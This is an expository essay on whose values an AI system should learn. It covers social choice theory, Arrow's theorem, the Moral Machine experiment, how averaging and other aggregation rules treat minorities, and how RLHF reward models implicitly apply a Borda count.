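# Whose Values Should an AI Learn? Combining Preferences Across Cultures and Representing Minority Groups

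## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions, preferences and norms. People disagree about all of these, so a developer who trains a system on human judgments has to decide whose judgments to collect, how much each one counts and what to do when they conflict. The subject draws on machine learning for training methods and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of procedures that turn many people's preferences into one collective choice. Social choice theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Its application to AI is recent. After a Berkeley workshop in December 2023, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) set out a research programme in *Social Choice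 for AI Alignment* and remarked that little work had yet connected the two fields.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her mother died last week and asks whether her mother is at peace. One reply speaks of God's mercy and a life after death. Another leaves religion out and talks about grief, memory and the people she might call. A more cautious reply asks what she and her mother believed before offering any comfort. Sensible people defend each reply. In a devout community, any decent neighbour would give the religious reply, and the secular one may sound cold. An atheist may find the religious reply presumptuous. Even the cautious reply is not neutral, because it treats faith as a private matter that a person must declare before others may speak of it, and many believers do not live that way.

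Conitzer and colleagues mention two ways to avoid committing to one answer. A model could vary its reply, since language models already choose their words partly at random, or it could list several answers. Varying the reply would give some mourners the wrong one by chance, and a list would be an insensitive reply to a grieving woman. The model needs a default behaviour, meaning what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different, and any default suits some people better than others.

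Letting each user choose would settle this case fairly well, because hardly anyone else is affected by how a chatbot consoles her. It works less well when the choice affects other people. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style only from its passengers. Fast driving saves them time but pollutes the air more for everyone else, who have no say in what the car learns. Baum cites a finding that programming alone can change a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13%.

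### Inclusion, weight and rule

Calls to align AI with "human values" conflate three decisions. One is inclusion, which determines whose judgments enter the process at all. Baum discusses several groups for whom this is hard to decide. Elections exclude children, but about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Nobody can ask future generations, and living people tend to discount their interests. Many would leave out violent criminals, but then someone has to define who is too antisocial to count, and ideas of mental illness have changed a great deal over the centuries. The same difficulty can arise within a single household. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post, gives the example of a domestic robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease.

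Weight is how much each included person or group counts. A reader who replied to that post asked whether everyone's values should count equally, including small children's, or whether people who have thought longer about ethics deserve more trust. In practice, weights are often accidental. Developers collect judgments from annotators, who compare a model's outputs and pick the better one. If 80 of 100 annotators live in one country and all 100 do the same amount of work, that country supplies 80% of the judgments, whatever its share of the world's population. An annotator who judges 1,000 pairs of answers also supplies ten times as many judgments as one who judges 100.

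The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns all these judgments into one collective choice or ranking. Majority voting and averaging are two examples. Two developers could consult the same people, count them equally and still build different systems because they combined the answers differently.

Most proposals change mainly one of these decisions. Recruiting annotators from more countries and inviting the public to help write a chatbot's principles both change inclusion. Adjusting a sample to match a population changes weight. Training methods that protect the worst-off group change the rule, and so do procedures that draft a compromise statement for a divided group to accept. A government or religious community that builds its own model narrows inclusion to a group in which most people agree, so the rule matters less, except to the dissenters. A few proposals replace people's present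 preferences with what they would want if they knew more, or with principles that people with different values could all accept as fair.

Baum divides the problem slightly differently, into standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing corresponds to inclusion. Measurement means finding out what each person values, which is difficult because someone may pick one answer when comparing two texts and defend the opposite when asked for a principle. Baum's larger argument is aimed at designers who turn to public opinion to avoid imposing their own ethics. He argues that society has many aggregate views they could defer to, depending on whom the designer counts and how. Designers can't leave that choice to the AI either, since any process for deciding who gets a vote must start with some set of voters. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to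 them. The argument is sound, but consultation is still worthwhile because a designer who asks ten thousand people imposes less than one who asks nobody.

### How a language model learns from human comparisons

In a chatbot, these decisions often take effect during a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer and colleagues described it in 2024 as the primary alignment method at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. RLHF relies on comparisons between answers because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

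1. Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The result writes fluently but may produce repetitive or harmful text.
2. The model generates two or more answers to a prompt. An annotator reads them and picks the better one by some stated criterion, such as helpfulness. Annotators repeat this over many prompts.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. It gives every answer a single score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
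4. Engineers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The outcome is a policy: the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer to a prompt.

The usual formula in step 3, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

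Equal scores predict an even split. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the scores must differ by about 0.41; if 90% do, by about 2.2. Step 4 can widen the split. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β·r) and rescales the results to add up to one, where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the model was equally likely to give either of two answers before training and β is 5, a 60–40 split among annotators becomes roughly an 88–12 split in what the model writes.

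The score for an answer does not record who liked it. It also does not directly record how much annotators cared, since one who finds a reply slightly clumsy and one who finds it deeply offensive each make a single choice.

### Error, taste and conflicting values

Halpern and colleagues explain that standard RLHF treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared correct answer. Sometimes that is right. Annotators who disagree about the boiling point of ethanol disagree about a fact, not about values, and adding more annotators will help. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each person is more likely than not to judge a factual question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be correct.

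The bereaved daughter's question is a harder case. Part of the disagreement is factual, since either there is life after death or there is not. But two people who agree that nobody can settle the factual part may still disagree about whether a chatbot should console her or be candid about what it does not know. Asking another thousand people would measure the split more precisely, but it would not show which side was mistaken.

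The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of such conflicts, called value pluralism. He argued that there are many genuine values and that they conflict, as liberty does with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when no one has misunderstood them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, he also held that values can be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure of their relative importance and no value always takes priority over another. If Berlin is right, reward models have a problem that more data cannot solve, because giving every answer a single score requires a common measure.

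Pluralism differs from relativism, the view that moral positions are like tastes and that nothing favours one over another. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, Berlin (1998) rejected the comparison of values to liking coffee with or without milk. He thought people can pursue only a finite number of values while remaining recognisably human, and that a person with enough imagination can see why someone else pursues a value she does not. Such understanding did not imply approval for Berlin, who held that he could understand how misinformed people came to embrace Nazism, but that others still had to fight them.

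Critics, among them Leo Strauss and Arnaldo Momigliano, replied that pluralism collapses into relativism anyway. A related objection in the encyclopedia entry is that a person who drinks black coffee can easily understand a taste for white, so understanding a value is not enough to distinguish pluralism from relativism. Berlin seems to need the stronger premise that another person's value makes some claim on us even when we rank it lower. For example, a parent who would never leave a family to paint can still feel the pull of art. This premise gives designers a reason to take dissenting annotators seriously and a reason to exclude some demands, such as a demand for cruelty. It gives them no formula for the ordinary conflicts in between, and Berlin denied that a general formula exists.

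### Majority rule, cycles and Arrow's theorem

A developer who has to choose a default anyway might put it to a vote. Majority rule is simple with two options but can break down with three. Suppose one voter ranks the replies to the bereaved user as religious, secular, cautious; a second ranks them secular, cautious, religious; and a third ranks them cautious, religious, secular. Two of the three prefer the religious reply to the secular one, two prefer the secular reply to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious reply to the religious one. The majority's preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. There is then no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and whoever sets the order of voting gains power over the result. If voters choose between the religious and secular replies first,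 the cautious one wins the final round; if they choose between the secular and cautious replies first, the religious one does.

Other rules always produce a ranking, but they disagree with one another. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three abstract options. Here are the votes, with the three replies in place of the original letters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
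|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Religious | Secular | Cautious |
| 4 | Religious | Cautious | Secular |
| 9 | Secular | Cautious | Religious |
| 4 | Cautious | Religious | Secular |
| 2 | Cautious | Secular | Religious |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so the cautious reply wins with 25 points, against 24 for the secular and 20 for the religious. Halpern and colleagues show that reward-model training, under ideal conditions, ranks answers in the same way as the Borda count. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, here the cautious reply, and transfers those ballots to their second choices, after which the religious reply wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here, and the secular reply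 wins once the narrowest majority is discarded.

Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid troubles of this kind altogether. He set out conditions that a good rule might have to meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their now standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
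- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority rule violates social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count violates independence because a voter who moves the secular reply from second place to last can change whether it beats the religious reply, even though she preferred the religious one all along.

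The theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad. Making one person dictator satisfies four of the conditions, but few would prefer that to a Borda count, despite its sensitivity to third options. The theorem also does not show how often a rule will go wrong. If the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, majority rule among an odd number of voters never cycles, and the median voter's favourite wins. How readily a chatbot discusses medication might fit this pattern, but the choice among religious, secular and cautious comfort need not.

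Arrow also assumed that people submit rankings, which don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. He left strength out deliberately because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring strength removes the impossibility only if the measurements can be compared between people. Voters can instead grade each option as excellent, good or poor. A rule that ranks options by their median grade can then meet versions of all five conditions if the number of voters is odd. But this depends on voters sharing an understanding of the grades. If they may apply very different thresholds for "good", a closely related impossibility applies. This matters in practice for a developer who pools ratings from many countries, since a four out of five may not mean the same thing in Seoul as in São Paulo.

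### Tyranny of the majority

A rule can give coherent results and still treat some people badly. If two voters out of three share one ranking and the third holds its exact reverse, majority rule never cycles, but it adopts the pair's ranking and the third voter gets her last choice. If this happens on many questions, the result is what nineteenth-century writers called the tyranny of the majority, a majority's use of collective decisions to override the interests or rights of a minority. Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), reasoned that if a single man with absolute power may abuse it against his opponents, a majority may do the same, and that its victims will find the legislature, the courts and public opinion all on the majority's side. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society can also enforce its opinions through custom and disapproval. The penalties are milder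 than a state's, but he wrote that this social tyranny "leaves fewer means of escape". One old remedy is to protect certain rights from being overridden by any vote.

A chatbot's default behaviour resembles Mill's case more than Tocqueville's. It punishes nobody, but it takes part in ordinary conversations about grief, marriage or child-rearing, and a user whose views were outvoted in training may meet the majority's assumptions every time she asks. A minority here is a group whose shared preferences differ from those of most of the population. It may or may not also be an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority, so a developer who records only nationality or religion can miss it.

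## The Moral Machine: averaging the moral choices of 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016, and millions of people played. Some of its creators then joined computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to turn the answers of 1.3 million players into an algorithm that could make such choices. The algorithm aggregates by taking an average, a rule simple enough that later researchers could calculate, under some assumptions, how much influence it leaves to a minority group.

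### The dilemmas and the players

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) presents players with dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Players click on the outcome they prefer. The 20 possible characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

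A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six contrasts twice each: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software also randomly varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. The random variation lets the researchers isolate each factor. When they compare how often players spared young and old characters across all dilemmas, for example, the other factors average out.

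Measured this way, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. Their strongest preferences were for people over pets (although criminals ranked below dogs), more lives over fewer, and young over old. They also showed weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

By the time of publication, the site had collected 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million. Participants found the site on their own rather than being recruited, and they could share a summary of their choices with friends, which helped it spread. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably resembles the internet-connected, technologically minded people who take an interest in driverless cars, and they warn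 policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what a society prefers.

"The Moral Machine experiment" reports that the more a country differs from the United States on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, the more its players' choices differ from those of Americans (the correlation is 0.49). This suggests that the site picked up real differences between countries, but it does not show that the players in any one country resemble their neighbours who never visited the site.

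The number of respondents also varied widely between countries, from 101 to 448,125 among the 130 countries with at least 100. If every respondent counts equally, the country with the most respondents has more than 4,000 times the weight of the one with the fewest. Designers can correct this by weighting responses by country or population, a choice that comes up again in the PRISM study of chatbot users.

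### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues gave each of the 130 countries nine scores, one per factor, and used a standard statistical method to group countries with similar scores. The three resulting clusters largely follow geography, although the method did not use it. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster combines Japan, Taiwan and other countries of Confucian culture with mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

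The clusters differ most on age and status. Southern countries have the strongest preferences for sparing the young and people of high status, while Eastern countries have much weaker ones. Southern players also put less weight on saving people rather than pets, and more on saving women and the physically fit, than players in the other clusters. All three clusters weakly prefer sparing pedestrians over passengers and moderately prefer sparing people who cross legally.

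Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. Players from individualistic cultures have a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Players from collectivist cultures, which stress respect for elders, have a weaker preference for saving the young. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions are more forgiving of jaywalkers, and players from countries with more income inequality treat rich and poor characters more unequally.

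Most of the differences are in how strong a preference is. In nearly all countries, for instance, players preferred to spare women, though by different margins. Similarly, dividing the 492,921 players who filled in a survey about themselves by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never produced two halves with opposite preferences on any factor. Agreement is still harder than this suggests, because two countries can both want to save the young and the larger group, yet disagree about a car that must hit either one child or three adults. The survey results also suggest that a minority group in this data may not match any census category.

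### From answers to an algorithm

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used an earlier part of the data to build a system that could choose for the car. It works in four steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The dataset held 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.
2. Learn a preference vector for each person. The researchers describe an outcome by 23 numbers: how many of each of the 20 character types die, how many die in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. A person's preference vector is a list of 23 matching weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score for that person, and a fitting procedure looks for the weights that best explain the choices she made.
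3. Average the vectors. The system adds up all 1.3 million lists and divides by the number of people, which leaves a single list of 23 weights.
4. Decide. When an accident is unavoidable, the car scores every outcome still open to it with the averaged weights and takes the highest.

The formula in step 2 resembles the Bradley–Terry model behind chatbot reward models. If β is a person's vector and x and z describe two outcomes, then

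P(she prefers x to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

where β·x is the score of x and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability.

Here is a small example with two weights instead of 23. Ana's vector has −1 for each adult who dies and −2 for each child. Ben's has −0.5 and −3. The car must hit three adults or one child. Ana's scores are −3 for hitting the adults and −2 for hitting the child, so she would save the adults, with a predicted probability of 84%. Ben's are −1.5 and −3, so he would save the child, with a predicted probability of 93%. The averaged weights are −0.75 and −2.5, which give −2.25 for hitting the adults and −2.5 for hitting the child, so the car saves the child.

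A vote between Ana and Ben would have been a tie, but Ben prevails under averaging because the gap between his two scores is wider than the gap between hers. That gap is a poor measure of strength of feeling, which Arrow left out of his theory, because the scores are fitted only to choices and reflect how predictable those choices are. The fitting procedure gives large weights to people whose choices follow a pattern without exception and small weights to people who waver. A player who always clicks on the side with the child may therefore affect the average more than one who agonises over every case.

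Averaging also removes a difficulty in the earlier election example, where three voting rules picked three different winners from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the averaged model replaces the individual voters, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under a large family of rules, including the Borda count and simple plurality. Removing a losing outcome from the list doesn't change the winner either. These properties are useful for a machine that has to choose in a fraction of a second. They hold because the averaged model has no separate camps of voters that could lead different rules to different winners.

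### The case for automating the average

Noothigattu and colleagues start from the lack of an agreed ethical theory. Philosophers have debated moral principles for centuries without settling them, and programmers cannot wait until they do. The proposal is to approximate the right answer with what society would choose, which machine learning can estimate for dilemmas nobody has voted on yet. They cite an earlier suggestion that the aggregate may be morally better than any single person's judgment, because individual mistakes cancel out. The car would use the aggregate only after every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and only if the law did not settle what to do. Legislators or ethicists could add further principles over time without leaving the car unable to decide.

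The averaged model's choices matched the results of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models in 98.2% of test cases with two possible outcomes and in 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with holding an election among the models, but this test does not measure how well the models describe real people. Fourteen choices per voter are few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with made-up voters and only ten weights, 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices did so 92.4% of the time.

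Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to remove much of the noise in players' choices. It should remove random slips, but it will not remove errors that many players share, such as those from clicking quickly through what looks like a game.

Some of the team also took part in a project with more careful voters. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue has to decide which of hundreds of organisations should receive each food donation. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared pairs of options, many of them making up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The method looks much stronger here than it does for cars, because the voters know the work and are deciding how their own organisation should operate.

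### How much a minority gets from an average

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) asked how often a minority prevails when a system averages preference vectors. Their model has two groups, a majority and a minority that makes up a share α of the population, where α is less than half. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector. The model scales each vector to length one, keeping only its direction, because doubling all of a person's weights would not change which outcome she ranks higher.

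The angle between two groups' arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 0° they agree on every dilemma, and at 180° they agree on none. If dilemmas are equally likely to lie in any direction, the share on which two groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°, so groups 90° apart disagree on half of all dilemmas and groups 150° apart disagree on five-sixths.

The average is a third arrow that lies between the other two. Whenever it disagrees with the majority's arrow, the minority has won a dispute. The minority's share of disputes is therefore

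(angle from the majority's arrow to the average) ÷ (angle between the two groups).

To find the first angle, draw the majority's arrow along a horizontal line and the minority's at an angle φ to it. The average is 1 − α parts of the majority's arrow and α parts of the minority's, so it extends (1 − α) + α cos φ horizontally and α sin φ vertically. Take a minority of 30%. When the groups are 90° apart, the average extends 0.7 horizontally and 0.3 vertically:

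arctan(0.3 / 0.7) = 23.2°, and 23.2 / 90 ≈ 26%.

When they are 150° apart, the horizontal part is 0.7 − 0.26 = 0.44 and the vertical part is 0.15:

arctan(0.15 / 0.44) = 18.8°, and 18.8 / 150 ≈ 12.5%.

The same calculation for other angles shows how the minority's share falls as the groups move apart.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
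|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4.3% |

A minority wins nearly its proportional share of disputes when it agrees with everyone else on almost everything, but that share falls to almost nothing as disagreement becomes nearly total. The sideways part of the minority's arrow pulls the average off the majority's line, and this part shrinks from 0.3 at 90° to 0.15 at 150°. Past 90°, the rest of the arrow points against the majority's and reduces the majority's pull, from 0.7 to 0.44 at 150°. That makes the average easier to turn, but not enough to match the widening angle between the groups.

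Even so, averaging treats the minority better than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, which the minority in this model would always lose. Feffer and colleagues object that this concession is less than proportional and shrinks when the minority has most to lose. It may also be small in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues found that their averaged model agreed with a Borda count in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes. With only two outcomes, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the averaged model overruled the majority of modelled voters in fewer than 2% of those tests.

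### When groups misreport their views

So far everyone has answered honestly, but Feffer and colleagues also show that if each group may report any arrow it likes, the majority can always get the result it wants. It calculates how far the minority will pull the average and adjusts its own report to cancel that pull. In the 90° example, the minority contributes 0.3 upwards. If the majority reports an arrow 25.4° below its true one, it contributes 0.7 × sin 25.4°, or 0.3, downwards. The two cancel, so the average points exactly along the majority's true arrow, and the minority's share of disputes drops from 26% to zero.

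The minority can also exaggerate or adjust its reported views, but with less effect. It cannot turn the average more than arcsin(α / (1 − α)) away from the majority's reported arrow, which for a 30% minority is the same 25.4°. If the groups are 150° apart and the majority stays honest, the minority does best by reporting an arrow about 115° from the majority's, which is more moderate than its real view. This raises the share of disputes decided in its favor from 12.5% to about 17%. The majority can cancel this gain if it anticipates the minority's report.

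A pair of reports is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if each group makes one definite report and neither could do better by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium the majority wins all the disputes. If the average pointed anywhere other than the majority's true view, the majority could do better by changing its report, so the reports would not be in equilibrium. They also prove that an equilibrium exists only when the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. When the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, at least one side always has a reason to change its report.

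Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the majority need not conspire to do this, because any member who knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average would choose the same report alone. This argument seems unconvincing for a website with over a million voters, where one person's answers barely move the average and she gains almost nothing by lying. Moral Machine players also clicked on choices rather than submitting preference vectors directly. The danger is more realistic when a few dozen voters have something at stake, as recipients of donated food do, or when a company or campaign can organise thousands of people to answer in a particular way.

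The results for honest answers also depend on the assumption that each group is uniform, which real groups are not. When members' arrows point in different directions, their combined arrow is shorter than that of a united group, so a divided majority would have less influence on the average. Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups to isolate the effect of averaging, and they maintain that the problems do not disappear when views vary within a group.

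Their assumption that dilemmas are spread evenly in every direction matters just as much, and it does not hold for real accidents. The minority would win more disputes than the angles suggest if most real disputes lay close to the majority's side of the average, and fewer if they lay on the other side. The 26% and 12.5% figures therefore illustrate how an average behaves and are not estimates for any actual population.

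### Medians and random dictatorship

The usual remedy for an average that people can manipulate is a median, because a voter cannot pull it toward her own view by exaggerating. There is more than one way to take the median of a set of preference vectors. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. In the two-group model it gives nobody a reason to lie, but it is worse for the minority than averaging. More than half the population shares the majority's vector, so the middle value of every weight is the majority's, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's vector, also equals the majority's vector in this model, and in general it does not prevent people from gaining by lying.

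Random dictatorship does better on both counts. The designer draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if she is drawn, and then she wants it to be accurate. A minority of 30% has a 30% chance of having its preferences followed, however far its views are from the majority's.

That is proportional only in probability. If the designer draws once and programs every car accordingly, the minority has a 30% chance of getting everything and a 70% chance of getting nothing. Drawing again for each accident would spread the minority's influence over time, but it would also leave each decision about who lives to one stranger's views, which would be hard to defend to a victim's family. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who objected that the method leaves too much to chance and doubted that one person's preferences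 should settle a momentous question for everyone.

### Sharing out a sequence of decisions

Because a car fleet will face many dilemmas, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) avoids the lottery by applying proportional representation to the whole sequence of decisions. If α% of voters agree with each other in every round, they should approve of at least α% of the decisions.

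The Method of Equal Shares is one rule that meets a version of this requirement. Suppose ten voters must make ten decisions, and seven of them always want one thing while the other three always want another. Each voter starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each decision costs one unit, split among its supporters. The seven win the first seven rounds because they each pay only a seventh of a unit per decision, while the three would each have to pay a third. By then the seven have spent all their money, so the three win the last three rounds. A majority vote in each round would have given the seven all ten decisions.

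Chandak and colleagues tried such rules on the Moral Machine data. About thirteen answers per person were too few to model each individual accurately, so they trained one model for each of 197 countries and let the models vote. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 samples from every country. They then ran 100 rounds with 100 possible outcomes each, and each country's model approved its favourite. They selected outcomes that the countries' models ranked very differently, because the models mostly agreed on randomly chosen ones and the choice of rule mattered less.

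The combined model behaved much like a simple vote count, choosing the same outcome as approval voting, which takes the option with the most approvals in each round, 84% of the time. Countries did not have equal influence, even though each had an equal share of the training data. The five rules that aim at proportionality spread satisfaction more evenly. They had a much lower Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all voters are equally satisfied, and satisfaction was higher for countries at the 25th percentile.

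These gains can come with little loss in average satisfaction. Chandak and colleagues also reran local and national contests from elections in California and Colorado, using anonymised ballots. Proportional approval voting, which gives less credit for each further decision that goes a voter's way, produced a more equal result than the method actually used, with almost no loss in average satisfaction. But it requires all the ballots for all the decisions in advance, which is possible for an election but not for road accidents. The Method of Equal Shares requires only the number of decisions in advance. Sequential Phragmén requires neither, but gives minorities a weaker guarantee.

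Under all of these rules, voters may sometimes do better by misreporting what they want. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in their setting can be strategyproof, meaning immune to such misreporting. Their experiment treats each country as a single voter, so Andorra could count for as much as India, and dissenters within a country have no vote of their own.

A more basic problem for cars is that, under a proportional rule, two identical accidents can end differently because of what happened in earlier ones. A pedestrian who dies because the other side was due a win does not benefit from the balance across many accidents. Taking turns is sensible when a department hires staff or a city chooses projects, because everyone lives with the whole series of decisions. Chandak and colleagues say that their results do not show such models are ready to automate moral reasoning. Maximin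 rules, which prioritize the worst-off group instead of sharing out decisions, appear in later work on chatbots.

### What a poll on dilemmas can justify

All of these rules take the players' answers as given. An old objection in ethics is that what people prefer does not by itself establish what anyone ought to do. This objection applies to the Moral Machine, where players valued executives above homeless people and dogs above criminals, and the preference for high status was stronger in unequal countries. An algorithm trained on their choices would carry that inequality into decisions about who dies. Proportional rules would not help, because they would still let each prejudice decide outcomes in proportion to its support among players.

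The design of the questions also affected the answers. Players could favour executives only because the site labelled them as executives. The site also presented each person's fate as certain, whereas a real car would have to estimate their chance of surviving. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge both points and call the choice of features contentious.

Awad and colleagues reply that engineers will have to program cars to respond to emergencies in some way, however rare the emergencies are, and that it is better to agree on the principles beforehand than to discover them after a crash. They do not think public opinion should necessarily be the main authority on those principles. But people who find a car's rules unacceptable may refuse to buy it or share the road with it, so whoever writes the rules needs to know where the public will object.

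The reply is a persuasive case for running the poll but a weaker one for automating the average, because the people who must decide can read the results and still reject some of them. In 2017, for example, a German government ethics commission issued rules for automated driving that put human life above animal life, as nearly all players would. The rules also prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, which contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues say that a government taking this position should be ready to explain it, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

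The system of Noothigattu and colleagues could accommodate the German rule because it lets legal constraints override the vote. The car would then ignore age, status and gender, and the averaged votes would decide only the remaining questions, such as how much weight to give the number of lives at stake compared with staying on course. The commission would have made the most disputed choice instead of the 1.3 million voters.

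## Chatbot training: how one reward score merges conflicting judgments

The researchers who averaged the Moral Machine votes chose their aggregation rule openly and argued for it. Developers who train a chatbot on annotators' comparisons also apply an aggregation rule, but usually without choosing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that the standard training objectives amount to particular voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

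### The vote inside the reward model

Reward-model training fits scores r with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The scores recover the annotators' view of a good answer if they all share one and make only occasional mistakes, but if their views differ, the scores reflect a compromise that may not match any actual person's view.

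Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this compromise is a ranking by Borda count, provided that annotators have compared every pair of answers many times and the reward model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score here is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly chosen other answers, which gives the same order as counting points from ballots.

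The proof has two steps. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal the win rate that annotators actually gave it. If the prediction were too low, raising that answer's score a little would improve the fit. In symbols, for every answer y,

Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all rivals z.

The right-hand side increases with r(y) in the same way for every answer, so ranking answers by r(y) gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

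The equation is much older than chatbots. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that people's choices follow the formula. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in close to its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, where the assumption fails when annotators have different values.

### How the first choice of three out of five loses

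*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours, which can stand for three answers to a prompt. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. The last column below shows the scores that best fit these preferences under the Bradley–Terry formula, with green's score set to zero.

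| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Borda count | Average win rate | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 0 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people put blue first. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Everyone prefers red to green, but only three of the five prefer blue to green, so red scores higher than blue when the formula places all three options on one scale.

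Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure, since blue is the majority's favourite and the Condorcet winner. But there is a case for red, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. The Borda count favours answers acceptable to most people over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. The cautious reply to the bereaved daughter won its Borda count in the same way. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this tendency rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

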